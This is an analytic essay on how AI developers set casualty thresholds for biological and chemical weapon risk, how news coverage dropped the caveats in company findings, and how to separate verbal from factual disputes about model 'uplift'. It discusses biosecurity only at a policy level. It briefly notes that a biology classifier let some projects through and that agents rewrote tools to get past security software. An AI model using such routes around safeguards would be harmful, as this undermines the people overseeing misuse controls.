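The anthrax letters infected 22 people, five of whom died, too few to meet any of the numerical thresholds. Some estimates put the total cost, including cleaning contaminated buildings, above $1 billion, but others are much lower. If the high estimates are right and cleaning counts as property damage, the letters would be a catastrophe under SB 53 because of the property damage alone.

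COVID-19 exceeds every threshold, but Anthropic's comparison with it is imprecise. Anthropic refers to events with "consequences" comparable to the pandemic's, which could mean the deaths, the economic damage, the closed schools or all of them. The reported toll of about 7 million deaths is also well below estimates that include unreported deaths. It is unclear whether a weapon that killed one million people and closed businesses around the world would be comparable.

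No event in the list has a death toll between those of the Tokyo attack and COVID-19, so a threshold of 100, 5,000 or a million deaths would exclude all three attacks and include the pandemic. These events can therefore help someone decide whether to count injuries, but not whether to set the threshold at hundreds or thousands of deaths.

SB 1047 would have been the hardest to apply. Emergency planners might well have called the Oregon poisonings a mass-casualty incident because hundreds of people fell ill in a small town, but a judge who took "casualties" to mean deaths would have disagreed, since nobody died.

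Definitions also differ in whether they concern what a weapon could do or what it did. SB 1047 covered weapons used in a way that "results in" mass casualties, while Anthropic's 2026 thresholds refer to a weapon's "potential". The Critical level in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* refers to new threats as dangerous as the agents in the highest-priority class of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which includes anthrax. The 2001 anthrax letters killed five people, but OpenAI associates that class of agents with "millions of deaths". The letters are therefore much more alarming when judged by potential than by results.

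### What changes with the number

The likelihood of an attack depends partly on how many victims it would have, and people who argue about likelihood often have different numbers in mind. No terrorist group has ever killed thousands of people with a biological or chemical weapon. A sceptic who cites this record is thinking of thousands of deaths, while a campaigner who cites the Tokyo sarin attack is thinking of dozens of victims, so both can be right about the history.

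The record of past attacks is good evidence of how often small attacks happen but poor evidence of how often very large ones do. If the chance of a terrorist attack killing thousands were 1 in 50 each year, there would still be about a 36% chance of fifty years without one (0.98 to the 50th power). If the yearly chance were 1 in 1,000, the chance of fifty years without one would be about 95%. The absence of such attacks therefore rules out neither figure. This matters for Google, which considers the "historical incidence and severity of related events" when it decides whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable.

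Yet the enormous ones may account for most of the expected harm. This example uses invented figures:

| Deaths in the attack | Chance in a year | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1 in 20 | 3 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 3 |
| 10 million | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 |

On these figures, the largest attack accounts for over 99% of the expected deaths, although it is 500 times less likely than the smallest. A developer that accepted the figures would put nearly all its effort into preventing a pandemic. But if the chance of the largest attack were 1 in 10 million, it would account for only one expected death a year, fewer than either of the others. Which attack to prioritize therefore depends on a probability that nobody can measure. This is one reason people who agree about what models can do still disagree about how much it matters.

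The skill an attacker needs also changes with the size of the attack. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* associates its High level with novices, known weapons and more frequent terrorist attacks, and its Critical level with experts, new weapons and millions of deaths. The claim that AI could help novices kill millions combines the novices from the High level with the deaths from the Critical level. It could be true, because some known pathogens have caused pandemics, and the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues tested tasks modelled on making a virus from a known genetic sequence. But it needs separate evidence, and a trial showing that novices can do one difficult task falls well short of that.

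Past attacks don't show a simple link between skill and the number of victims. The Oregon attackers needed little expertise and made more people ill than the anthrax letters did. The FBI concluded that a microbiologist at a US Army laboratory sent the letters, though he died before any trial and some scientists doubt the conclusion. Aum Shinrikyo, the cult behind the Tokyo attack, had money and specialists but killed fewer people there than a single bomb often does. But all of these attacks were small. Nobody has deliberately caused a pandemic, so no past case shows how much skill that would take.

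Meta's framework follows a similar pattern to OpenAI's. It counts medium-impact weapons only for people with low or moderate skill, apparently because more people could then make them, which would make attacks more frequent. Highly skilled people are rarer, so Meta includes them only when the possible harm is greater. The reasoning is sound, but Meta gives no numbers, so an outsider can't check whether it has drawn the line between medium and high impact sensibly.

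The choice of number also determines which agents are relevant. Salmonella, anthrax and sarin harm mainly the people whom the attacker exposes, which limits the toll. A contagious disease can spread far beyond them. If each infected person infects two others, 10 cases lead to more than 300,000 new cases in the fifteenth round of infection (10 × 2 to the 15th power). A threshold of 50 victims therefore covers poisons, chemicals and food-borne bacteria as well as contagious viruses, while a threshold set at the toll of COVID-19 leaves little except contagious diseases.

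Anthropic's upper threshold covers both chemical and biological weapons, but it is hard to see how a chemical weapon could have consequences comparable to the pandemic's. The chemical part of the threshold therefore seems to apply to almost nothing. OpenAI builds safeguards against both kinds of threat but gives priority to biological tests because biological weapons could do more harm.

The harm an agent does also depends on the defences against it. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic said a model might later need weaker safeguards if biological defences improved. Vaccines, drugs and early detection can reduce deaths, so a weapon that would kill thousands in one decade might kill dozens in the next. A developer that defines its threshold by deaths has to keep updating its estimate of these defences, even if the model never changes.

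A high threshold keeps attention on the worst outcomes, which is OpenAI's reason for choosing one. A low threshold includes attacks of a size that has already occurred, so a developer can check its assumptions against real cases. But a developer that has to document every route to 50 serious injuries may spend less time on the routes to a pandemic. The choice makes little difference for some safeguards, since a filter can refuse to help with a dangerous pathogen without an estimate of the death toll. But the developer needs that estimate to decide which pathogens the filter should cover and how many harmless questions it is willing to block.

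## How hedged findings change in headlines and testimony

Few people read a system card, and most learn about a company's findings from a news story, a post that quotes the story, or a remark at a hearing. In the system card, the company usually specifies whom the model might help and how sure it is. A headline has room for about a dozen words, and an editor often writes it instead of the reporter. Those qualifications are often the first words cut.

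### Claude Opus 4, May 2025

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards, it wrote that it had "not yet determined" whether the model needed them and that it might remove them if it concluded that the model was below the threshold. In its full report, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company explained that it had begun preparing the safeguards for models it expected soon.

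The best-known account, Perrigo's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* in TIME, opened by reporting that today's newest models "might be capable of helping would-be terrorists create bioweapons or engineer a pandemic", which it attributed to Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist. Several paragraphs later it quoted Kaplan again: "We're not claiming affirmatively we know for sure this model is risky." The article covered the essentials of the company's doubt, but a reader who stopped after the first paragraph would have missed most of it. The word "triggers" in the headline also suggests that the model had been found to be dangerous, when Anthropic had chosen to add the safeguards before it knew whether they were needed.

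Much of the article's dramatic language came from Kaplan himself. He told TIME that someone could try to synthesise "something like COVID or a more dangerous version of the flu", and that Anthropic's modelling suggested "this might be possible". He also said Opus 4 had performed at a "significantly greater" level than Google search in the company's uplift trials. The article doesn't give the scores, or mention that the result fell just inside the range Anthropic had called acceptable.

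The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, then quoted Kaplan's remark about COVID in a newsletter without the rest of the interview. Coffey's *Anthropic's new AI makes it easier for terrorists to create bioweapons*, published in a personal newsletter, quoted the Center's version and presented what Kaplan had said "might be possible" as a prediction that "has quickly become a reality".

Other retellings changed the reason for the safeguards or the identity of the attacker. eWeek's *OpenAI Warns Its Next AI Models May Help Create Bioweapons* said Anthropic had added safeguards "given the model's higher risk", but Anthropic had added them because it didn't know whether the risk was high enough to require them. Xataka On's headline, *Claude 4 Envisions a Future Where AI Models Could Blackmail and Create Biological Weapons*, describes the AI as building the weapons, but in the article Kaplan is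 talking about people who ask the model for guidance.

The Decoder's short news story kept the hedge in one sentence, reporting that it "remains unclear" whether the model strictly required the safeguards, and that activating them early let Anthropic test them in practice.

Some readers who saw the hedge were unsure what it meant. In the discussion of *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, one person was "slightly confused" about how a model that has reached the level differs from one that Anthropic treats as if it had. Users are unaffected because the same filters run either way, but the distinction determines whether Opus 4 is good evidence that AI can help terrorists.

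### ChatGPT agent, July 2025

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes a system that does multi-step research and can operate a web browser. OpenAI released it under the safeguards for its High level in biology. In a statement quoted in Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent*, the company acknowledged that "we do not have definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but said it had chosen "a precautionary approach".

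Transformer also reported the test results behind the caution. On a benchmark called World-Class Biology, the agent got four questions out of ten right, compared with 1.5 for OpenAI's earlier o3 model. On a test about acquiring pathogens, it got past an error that had usually stopped earlier models. It did about as well as o3 on some other tests. These results are a fair reason for concern, but ten questions is a small test, and none of the results shows a novice succeeding at any task.

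Fortune's headline, *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid dangerous bioweapon development* (Nolan, 2025), claimed an ability that OpenAI had said it could not establish. The summary underneath was softer, but it still said safety researchers had "found" that the model "could also potentially help novices", when they had found that they could no longer be confident it couldn't.

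Semafor's *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025) also drops a hedge in its headline, since the story's first sentence says only that the model "might raise" the risk. The story then explains that OpenAI was treating the model as High because it could potentially "meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm". In OpenAI's sentence, those words follow "we do not have definitive evidence that this model could", which Semafor left out. The quoted words are exact, so a reader would have to look up the full sentence to notice the omission.

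IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Classifies ChatGPT Agent as High Bio-Risk, Strengthens Safety Measures* called the agent "a high bio-risk tool". But OpenAI's High level describes what a model can do, and the risk also depends on the safeguards around it. A High model with effective filters could pose less risk than a weaker model with none. *Risky Business*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, was more accurate. It explained the rating as meaning that OpenAI believes "there is a risk" that the agent could meaningfully help novices. This is slightly stronger than OpenAI's wording, but about as close as a one-line explanation gets.

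Dropping a hedge can also understate the evidence. "No definitive evidence" is easy to shorten to "no evidence", but OpenAI had some evidence, including the benchmark results.

### The Fable 5 and Mythos 5 system card, June 2026

Two weeks after rewording its threshold for novel weapons, Anthropic published a system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 with two findings that look contradictory. Without safeguards, Mythos 5 "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but it had not crossed the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons.

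Both findings can be true because, since May, the threshold has depended on whether a model can replace scarce experts, not whether it can help a strong team. Under the earlier wording, the first finding would have nearly implied that Mythos 5 had crossed the threshold.

Even a report that quotes the card accurately can mislead. Reporting only the uplift makes the company look reckless for releasing anything related to the model, while reporting only the uncrossed threshold makes the model sound harmless. To reconcile the two findings, a journalist needs to know how the threshold is defined, and that definition doesn't fit in a headline.

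Anthropic has not always kept the distinction clear. In its 10 September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), it wrote that its 2025 models were well below "the threshold where they could meaningfully assist a sophisticated user" in dangerous biological research, but that it could no longer give that assurance for current models. No threshold in its policy has that wording. If one did, the June finding about Mythos 5 would seem to put that model over it.

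### The threat report of September 2026

The threat report covers misuse of Claude from December 2025 to August 2026 in seven areas, one of them biology. The five biology cases are a grant application for virus research at a military institute, plans for bird flu experiments, a grant application about poxviruses, and two projects on venoms and toxins with largely medical aims. Anthropic described all five as uses that "could support biological weapons development". It called the people involved "working scientists", did not assert that they intended harm, and withheld their countries. In its conclusion it took the cases as evidence "not of the imminence of biological threats currently uplifted by Claude", but of significant dual-use research by state-linked groups that evade its controls. (Dual-use research can serve both peaceful and harmful ends.)

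Several large news organisations kept a hedge in their headlines. "Possible" appears in The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* (Volz), CNN's *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* (McPhillips), CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* development, and Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*. The headline of the Associated Press story on ABC7 Los Angeles, *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026), also includes "could have supported biological weapons".

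Others dropped the doubt:

- Engadget ran *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research* (Campbell, 2026).
- HotHardware, a technology site, ran *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (Leong, 2026).
- The National ran *AI has been misused for biological weapons research, surveillance and cyber attacks* (Combs, 2026).
- India's Free Press Journal ran *Anthropic Says It Blocked State-Linked Scientists From Using Claude For Bioweapons Research*.

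The articles under these headlines were mostly more careful. Leong called the projects "dual-use" and left open whether the threats were "scientific or nefarious", while Combs quoted "could support" in his first sentence. The Free Press Journal's article reported that Anthropic had found no concrete instance of a scientist using its technology for outright nefarious purposes. The exception is the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons*, whose opening sentence describes researchers as using the models "to develop biological weapons", without qualification.

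Even "possible efforts to build biological weapons" is not quite what Anthropic wrote. Research on how a virus evades the immune system could support a weapon whoever does it, so that potential use isn't enough reason to call the research a possible effort to build one. Whether these scientists were making a weapon depends on their purpose, which Anthropic couldn't determine. Jacob Klein, its head of threat intelligence, told The New York Times that the company didn't know whether the chikungunya research "was meant to be weaponised", although he found it concerning that a military institution was doing it.

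Other details shifted too:

| Anthropic's report | In the coverage | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| A 30-day sweep found about 35 research efforts, "most of them ordinary civilian science" | McPhillips gave about 35 efforts "with potentially concerning activity" | Ordinary research became suspicious |
| The bird flu project was a plan in its "very early phases" | Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, wrote that a scientist "spent weeks trying to turn" the virus into a strain better suited to spreading between people | Planning became an attempt |
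| Countries withheld in the biology cases | China and Russia appear in the headline of The Indian Express' *Anthropic blocks weapons work queries on Claude AI from China, Russia users*, above an article that opens with biology | The countries come from the cases about conventional weapons |
| Iran-linked cases concern surveillance, influence and naval targets | Fox Business joined them to the biology cases in one headline | A reader may link Iran to the biology |

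Anthropic contributed to the confusion. The introduction to its report describes all the cases, including the biological ones, as operations in which "threat actors tried to use Claude for malicious activity". The disclaimer about intent comes much later, in the biology section. The Associated Press began its story with efforts by "bad actors" to use the models for "malicious activity", including research that could have led to biological weapons. This accurately summarizes the introduction but contradicts the biology section.

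### A line about hackers in a story about germs

CNN's story also quoted the report's claim that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers." In the report, this is a heading in the section on cyberattacks. The next sentence is about "the cybersecurity skills of AI models", and the examples are a hacktivist, financially motivated criminals and a state spy. McPhillips quoted that next sentence too, but she placed the passage between a paragraph about the working scientists and one about the chikungunya grant, in an article whose headline was about bioweapons. A reader would naturally conclude that AI now lets amateurs make biological weapons.

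By contrast, none of the five cases in the biology section involves a novice. Anthropic argued there that people who openly state a malicious purpose are often unsophisticated, while capable ones hide theirs. It estimated that Claude's help in the bird flu case was mainly clerical. The Associated Press correctly applied the line to cyberattacks.

Moving the line from hacking to biology matters because the two fields differ in how much tacit knowledge they require. A hacker can run the model's output directly, and the report describes agents that rewrote their own tools after security software caught them. Someone with a lab protocol still needs cells, equipment and practice. Evidence of uplift for unskilled hackers is therefore weak evidence of uplift for unskilled biologists.

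In the cyber section of its threat report, Anthropic defines "uplift" as a capability boost, "or how much more harm was caused with AI versus without AI", and looks at speed, scale and depth. Investigators reading an attacker's conversations don't have the comparison group that researchers have in a trial, so they have to estimate what the attacker could have done alone. Both kinds of evidence are useful, but a journalist who treats "uplift" in a threat report and in a trial as the same quantity will be comparing an investigator's judgement with an experiment's result.

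### Lost qualifications that reassure

Most complaints about coverage concern exaggerated danger. Some of the losses in September made the situation sound safer than it was.

"Blocked" appears in half the headlines above. Anthropic did cut off many of the accounts it found, but usually after Claude had helped them. Its classifier blocked the original chikungunya request, and the company later banned the accounts, but the operator of the platform behind the request regained access within days and the platform's users kept reaching Claude. The bird flu researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude's weaker models over several weeks. In the poxvirus case, Claude drafted the whole grant application in about an hour. The two toxin projects ran "largely unimpeded" by the biological classifier, which Anthropic had designed to keep known weapons from novices. The company eventually banned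 those accounts for using Claude from countries where it isn't available.

Some coverage also dropped a qualifier from the sentence about older models. Anthropic claimed that Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5 were far from meaningfully assisting "a sophisticated user". Volz reported that the older models "were not yet able to meaningfully assist in conducting dangerous biological research". Without the sophisticated user, this seems to contradict Anthropic's position in May 2025, when it could not rule out that Opus 4 would help novices, but the two statements concern different people. The Associated Press quoted the sentence with the user in it. The Indian Express mentioned "a skilled user" in one paragraph and omitted the user in another.

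Null results can be overstated in the same way. RAND announced its 2024 trial of fifteen teams in a press release titled *Current Artificial Intelligence Does Not Meaningfully Increase Risk of a Biological Weapons Attack*. The word "Current" is a good qualification and has held up well, but a trial of fifteen teams was too small to show that AI "does not meaningfully increase" the risk. The 2026 laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues had as its main result no significant difference on the core tasks. That is as easily retold as "AI does not help", which the trial was also too small to show.

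### Coverage that kept the doubt

Several news articles kept the uncertainty. Axios's *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) quoted Anthropic's sentence about imminence. Fox Business reported that Anthropic was not alleging intent to harm. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* said that Anthropic "doesn't actually know" whether the researchers were trying to develop a deadly pathogen.

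Gounder, a doctor who writes a health newsletter, asked the biodefence scholar Gregory Koblentz whether Anthropic had caught a bioweapons programme. Koblentz pointed out that all the pathogens discussed already circulate in parts of the world, so studying them is not suspicious in itself, and that the US military also funds research on infectious diseases. He said the scientists' evasion of Anthropic's controls could indicate secrecy, or could mean they wanted the best tools for their careers. He thought it would be a leap to treat the cases as evidence of a secret weapons programme.

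Two former officials who read the report before publication went further than it did. Andrew Weber, an assistant secretary of defense under President Obama, told The New York Times that the findings were "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading models. Susan Monarez, who briefly directed the CDC in 2025, saw evidence to support concerns about "bad actors". Weber may have had other reasons for his view, and he also said that Russia, China and North Korea continue to develop biological weapons. But since he had reviewed the report, readers could easily take his description of the scientists as its conclusion, even if the reporter's own wording was careful.

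### Testimony

Dario Amodei gave influential testimony on this subject to a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee on 25 July 2023, describing a six-month study that Anthropic had carried out with biosecurity experts. He said that some steps in making a biological weapon require knowledge that people can't find on Google or in textbooks, and that the AI tools of the day could fill in some of those steps, but incompletely and unreliably. Extrapolating to the systems he expected in two to three years, he saw a substantial risk that AI would fill in all the missing pieces and let many more people carry out large-scale biological attacks, unless developers put guardrails in place.

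Amodei's testimony was careful. He gave a baseline (Google and textbooks) and kept his statement about the present separate from his forecast, which had a date and a condition. But he didn't say how much help would count as filling in a step, who the "many more" people were, or what he counted as large-scale. Anthropic also kept the details of the study secret, so senators had to take its findings on trust. Someone quoting him from memory is likely to keep the part about large-scale attacks and drop the part about unreliability, since the forecast was the reason he was testifying.

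Amodei's forecast covered July 2025 to July 2026. At the start, OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence of meaningful help to novices, and the laboratory trial in Cambridge was under way. By the end, Anthropic had reported significant uplift, but for well-resourced actors. Nothing published shows AI filling in all the missing pieces for a large number of new people. That doesn't refute Amodei, because he described a risk that was conditional on missing guardrails, and developers did add guardrails. A conditional forecast of a risk is very hard to prove wrong, which is a weakness in testimony meant to support legislation.

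Surveys of experts can combine present and expected risks in a single figure. Bettelheim and Owens reported that 70% of more than 100 national security experts surveyed by the Institute for Security and Technology believed that AI meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a bioweapon "or will within two to three years". The total would be 70% whether 60% thought the increase had already happened and 10% expected it, or the reverse. A senator who is told that "70% of experts believe AI increases the risk" can't tell these cases apart, though they might call for different laws.

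Spoken warnings can keep the distinction too. Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, told CNN that AI could build "extinction-level bioweapons". He began the warning with "If you extrapolate into the future", and McPhillips kept those words when she quoted him.

### Research on lost caveats

Researchers who study health news have measured this kind of loss systematically. In the best-known study, published in the BMJ, a medical journal, Petroc Sumner and colleagues (2014) examined 462 press releases on health research that leading British universities issued in 2011, and 668 related news stories. They compared the claims in each with those in the original scientific papers.

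A good deal of the exaggeration was already in the press releases:

| Exaggeration | Press releases that had it | News stories that had it when the release did | News stories that had it when the release did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers went beyond the paper | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| A correlation became a cause | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| A result in animals became a claim about people | 36% | 86% | 10% |

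The study was observational, so it can't prove that the press releases caused the exaggeration in the news. But journalists work from press releases, and gaps this large are hard to explain otherwise. The last column also shows that between a tenth and a fifth of stories were exaggerated even when the press release was not. Sumner and colleagues found little evidence that exaggerated releases attracted more coverage.

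In 2016 the same group added 534 press releases from scientific journals and examined their caveats. Releases with caveats got no less coverage, and the odds that a news story would carry a caveat were between nine and ten times as high when the release had one. In a randomised trial published in 2019, Rachel Adams and colleagues worked with nine British press offices to change the wording of 312 press releases before they went out. Assigning releases more cautious wording had no clear effect on the news, partly because the press offices didn't always use it. Releases that did use cautious wording were associated with more cautious stories and no loss of coverage, but this is again only a correlation.

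These findings fit parts of the AI cases. The phrase about "malicious activity" in Anthropic's introduction had much the same effect as an exaggerated press release, and Kaplan's line about COVID came from the company. The findings fit ChatGPT agent less well, because OpenAI put its caveat at the front of the sentence and several outlets still left it out. University press releases are also short, whereas the threat report ran to 154 pages, so the position of a caveat may matter more in the report. A company that wants its doubts reported could put them in its title and first paragraph, which would have no downside if the health research also applies to AI.

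The four announcements can't show how often caveats disappear. They are prominent cases about an alarming subject, and lost hedges are easier to notice than accurate stories. The September stories also aren't independent, since Tom's Guide and the Free Press Journal both cited The New York Times, and one newspaper's paraphrase can turn up in many others. Estimating the rate would require a list of every biological finding that AI companies published over some period, all the coverage of each, and readers who scored the claims without knowing which outlet had made them. Sumner's group did something close to this for health news, but nobody seems to have done it for AI and biological weapons.

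## Which disagreements are about words and which are about facts

Two people can agree on every number in a trial and still disagree about whether AI gives novices "meaningful uplift", because one calls a gain of a few percentage points meaningful and the other doesn't. More data would not settle that disagreement, but it could settle one between people who expect different results from the next trial. The two kinds of disagreement are easy to confuse because people use the same words in both, but philosophers have a test that helps to separate them.

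### Banning the disputed word

Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes* (2011), calls a dispute verbal if it arises wholly because the two sides disagree about what a word means. In an example he takes from William James, a man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the trunk is always between them. Whether the man goes round the squirrel depends on what "going round" means. He does if it means being north of the squirrel, then east, south and west of it, but not if it means being in front of the squirrel, then beside it, then behind it. Everyone agrees where the man and the squirrel were at each moment, so there is nothing left to argue about once someone separates the two meanings.

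Chalmers' test has three steps:

1. Ban the disputed word.
2. Ask both sides to state what they disagree about without it.
3. If they can, and the restated disagreement is not itself verbal, the dispute was at least partly about something other than the word. If they can't, it was probably only about the word.

People can test whether a disagreement is about a word or a fact by restating their claims without the word and seeing whether they still disagree. People arguing about whether a defendant is a murderer can still disagree about whether he used the knife, while those arguing about whether Pluto is a planet may have nothing left to disagree about. If a restated claim contains another doubtful word, they can remove that one too.

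Chalmers offers this test as a rule of thumb, not a definition. The same sentence can start a verbal dispute between one pair of people and a factual dispute between another. The test can also fail for very basic words. If a language's only moral word were "good", people who disagreed about morality would still disagree after giving it up, but they could not state the disagreement.

He also points out that some verbal disputes matter a great deal, for example when a court has to decide what a law covers, or when a word such as "torture" changes how people see an act. The word "meaningful" in a company's safety framework matters in the same way. Two employees may agree fully on what a model can do and still have to decide whether it crosses the threshold, because safeguards depend on the answer. It would be a mistake for them to declare the dispute over, though Cohnitz (2020) observes in *Verbal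 Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements* that this seems to be the right response to a merely verbal dispute. If they stop using the word "meaningful", they may find that they disagree about whether this much help justifies the safeguards, which is a question of values that no trial can settle.

### Four published claims

The fullest case for worry by the head of an AI company is Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). He mainly fears that future systems, like "a genius in everyone's pocket", could coach a person of average ability through making and releasing a biological weapon over weeks or months, much as a technical support worker helps a customer fix a computer. He makes a narrower claim about existing models, which he thinks are probably approaching the point where, without safeguards, they could help someone with a science or engineering degree outside biology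 complete the whole process.

The table compares his essay with three other texts on the four questions that anyone making a claim about uplift has to answer. It also lists the models each text covers, because some apparent conflicts are between claims about different years.

| | Amodei | Peppin and colleagues | Hong and colleagues | Brent and McKelvey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which models? | Mid-2025 and later | Public chatbots of 2023 and 2024 | Mid-2025 | Three from 2024 |
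| Compared with what? | Google, for information; not stated for "success" | The internet | The internet with AI blocked | Not stated in RAND's summary |
| For whom? | Someone with a "STEM degree" outside biology | "An actor" | People with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience | "Motivated users" |
| How much help? | "Perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success" | No "meaningful" increase in risk | About 1.4 times the success on a typical task (interval 0.74 to 2.62) | Accurate guidance on a laboratory task |
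| How much harm? | Casualties potentially in the millions or more | An attack of unstated size | None, since the tasks were harmless stand-ins | "Catastrophic outcomes", no number |

Only Amodei comes close to answering all four, but he doesn't explain what "success" means or what he compares it with.

### What remains of each conflict

The sharpest contradiction seems to be between Brent and McKelvey, whose title claims that AI models "increase biological weapons risk", and Peppin and colleagues, who concluded that chatbots of about the same age don't meaningfully increase it. But both claims can be true if they are restated without the words "risk", "increase" and "meaningfully". Brent and McKelvey would then claim that three chatbots gave accurate instructions for a task that produces a live virus, and Peppin and colleagues would claim that, in the studies they reviewed, people with chatbots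 had not planned attacks significantly better than people with the internet.

Brent and McKelvey think safety assessments are wrong to assume that making a weapon takes tacit knowledge. Peppin and colleagues quote other scholars' complaint that people commonly overlook its importance. The two sides may mean different things by "tacit knowledge", so the question has to be restated without that phrase, as whether someone with good written advice and no teacher can do the work by hand. They would probably still answer it differently. They could also disagree about whether the internet already offers advice as good as the chatbots'. The dispute is therefore partly about words and partly about facts.

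The same treatment of all six pairs gives these results:

| Pair | What remains after restating both claims |
|---|---|
| Peppin and colleagues, Brent and McKelvey | Conflict over whether written advice is enough for hands-on work |
| Amodei, Peppin and colleagues | Conflict over what the models of 2023 added to a search engine; otherwise compatible |
| Amodei, Hong and colleagues | Conflict only if "success" means laboratory work, and then only over "tripling" |
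| Amodei, Brent and McKelvey | Agreement about the direction, possible conflict about the date |
| Peppin and colleagues, Hong and colleagues | Compatible |
| Hong and colleagues, Brent and McKelvey | Compatible about learning without a teacher, in tension about how much models add |

Amodei writes that by the end of 2023 models were clearly giving information on some steps beyond what Google could give. Peppin and colleagues cite a US commission's conclusion from January 2024 that models offered nothing new beyond the internet. These claims make the same comparison over the same period, so they can't both be right if "beyond the internet" means beyond what a searcher can find. Both could be right if it means beyond what exists anywhere online. The factual question is whether a model of late 2023 could explain any step that a skilled searcher with plenty of time could not find explained.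 Anyone with access to those models could still check this.

Amodei's claim and the trial by Hong and colleagues both concern the models of mid-2025. If Amodei's "likelihood of success" refers to written plans, the trial didn't measure it. If it refers to a typical laboratory task, a doubling is within the trial's interval but a tripling is outside it. If it refers to a finished weapon, nobody has measured it.

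Amodei may agree with Brent and McKelvey less than he seems to. Chalmers notes that people can seem to agree only because they understand a word differently. Brent and McKelvey wrote that models from 2024 were "already capable of guiding motivated users to develop biological weapons". If "guiding" means getting people through the whole process, those models could already do what Amodei thought the models of January 2026 were only approaching.

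The trial by Hong and colleagues partly supports Brent and McKelvey, because many people without AI taught themselves to grow cells. It also counts somewhat against them, because the people with AI did no better on the core tasks, even though they used newer models than the ones Brent and McKelvey had tested.

### Which readings imply which

Some readings of a claim are stronger than others, meaning that if the stronger reading is true, the weaker one must be too.

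- **Compared with what?** If people do better with a chatbot than with a search engine, they also do better than people with no tools, provided that a search engine doesn't make people worse. The reverse doesn't follow. If 20 people in 100 succeed with a chatbot, 20 with a search engine and 3 with nothing, the chatbot beats having nothing and adds nothing to search.
- **How much help?** Tripling the chance of success implies doubling it, and doubling it implies some increase. Being able to finish a whole project implies being able to do each step. But someone who manages each of three independent steps half the time will finish all three only one time in eight.
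- **How much harm?** A weapon that can kill a million people can also kill more than 50, but most weapons that can kill 50 can't kill a million.
- **For whom?** If a beginner can complete a task with a model's help, a trained biologist with the same model almost certainly can too. A biologist's success shows much less about beginners.

Ability and uplift are different. If a model raises a beginner's chance of finishing a task from 0% to 10% while a specialist's chance stays at 95%, the specialist is still far more able but has gained nothing from the model. Uplift for novices therefore doesn't imply uplift for experts, or vice versa, and researchers have to measure each separately. Similarly, a model might help someone cause a pandemic but add nothing to a crude poisoning that people could already carry out without it.

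The order is reversed for denials, so the strongest denial rejects the weakest claim, that a chatbot is better than having no tools. If a chatbot is no better than having no tools, it is also no better than a search engine, as long as searching does no harm. But proof that it is no better than a search engine does not show that it is useless.

The title of an Effective Altruism Forum post about the trial by Hong and colleagues, *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, overstates the result, since the trial found only no significant difference. The post itself says, more carefully, that the models didn't significantly help novices. It argues that help for experts will come first and matters more for the worst outcomes, and a null result about novices is not evidence against that.

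### How weak evidence comes to support a strong claim

Shackel (2005), in *The Vacuity of Postmodernist Methodology*, used the term "motte and bailey doctrine" for a way of exploiting the gap between strong and weak readings of a claim. The name comes from a type of medieval castle. Its owners lived in the bailey, a pleasant area of land behind a ditch that was hard to defend, and retreated to the motte, a stone tower on a mound, when attackers came. In the doctrine, people assert an exciting claim (the bailey) until somebody objects, fall back on a dull one that they can defend (the motte), and return to the exciting one when the critic has gone.

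Shackel was writing about postmodernist philosophy, but people can easily make the same manoeuvre with claims about AI and weapons. "AI can help people make biological weapons" is easy to defend if it means that a chatbot explains biology better than no source at all, but alarming if it means that a chatbot can make a novice capable of killing thousands.

In a later post on the Oxford blog Practical Ethics, Shackel wrote that a motte and bailey doctrine is a set of claims, not itself a fallacy. The basic fallacy it makes possible is to treat arguments for the defensible claim as support for the exciting one, which he sums up as "Motte, therefore Bailey". He added that it's unfair to accuse people of that fallacy when different people made the two claims, although anyone who endorses the whole doctrine can be criticized for it.

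Writers can turn a weak claim into a strong one without intending to deceive. Amodei writes that Anthropic's measurements show models "perhaps" doubling or tripling the likelihood of success, but he doesn't identify the measurements. The company's best-known result from that period is a trial in which people with Claude Opus 4 scored about 2.5 times as high on written plans as people without it. If that is his evidence, he has treated a ratio of scores as a ratio of probabilities of success. He also writes that the measurements led Anthropic to decide that the model "needed" its stricter safeguards, but when the company released the model in May 2025, it wrote that it had not yet determined whether they were necessary.

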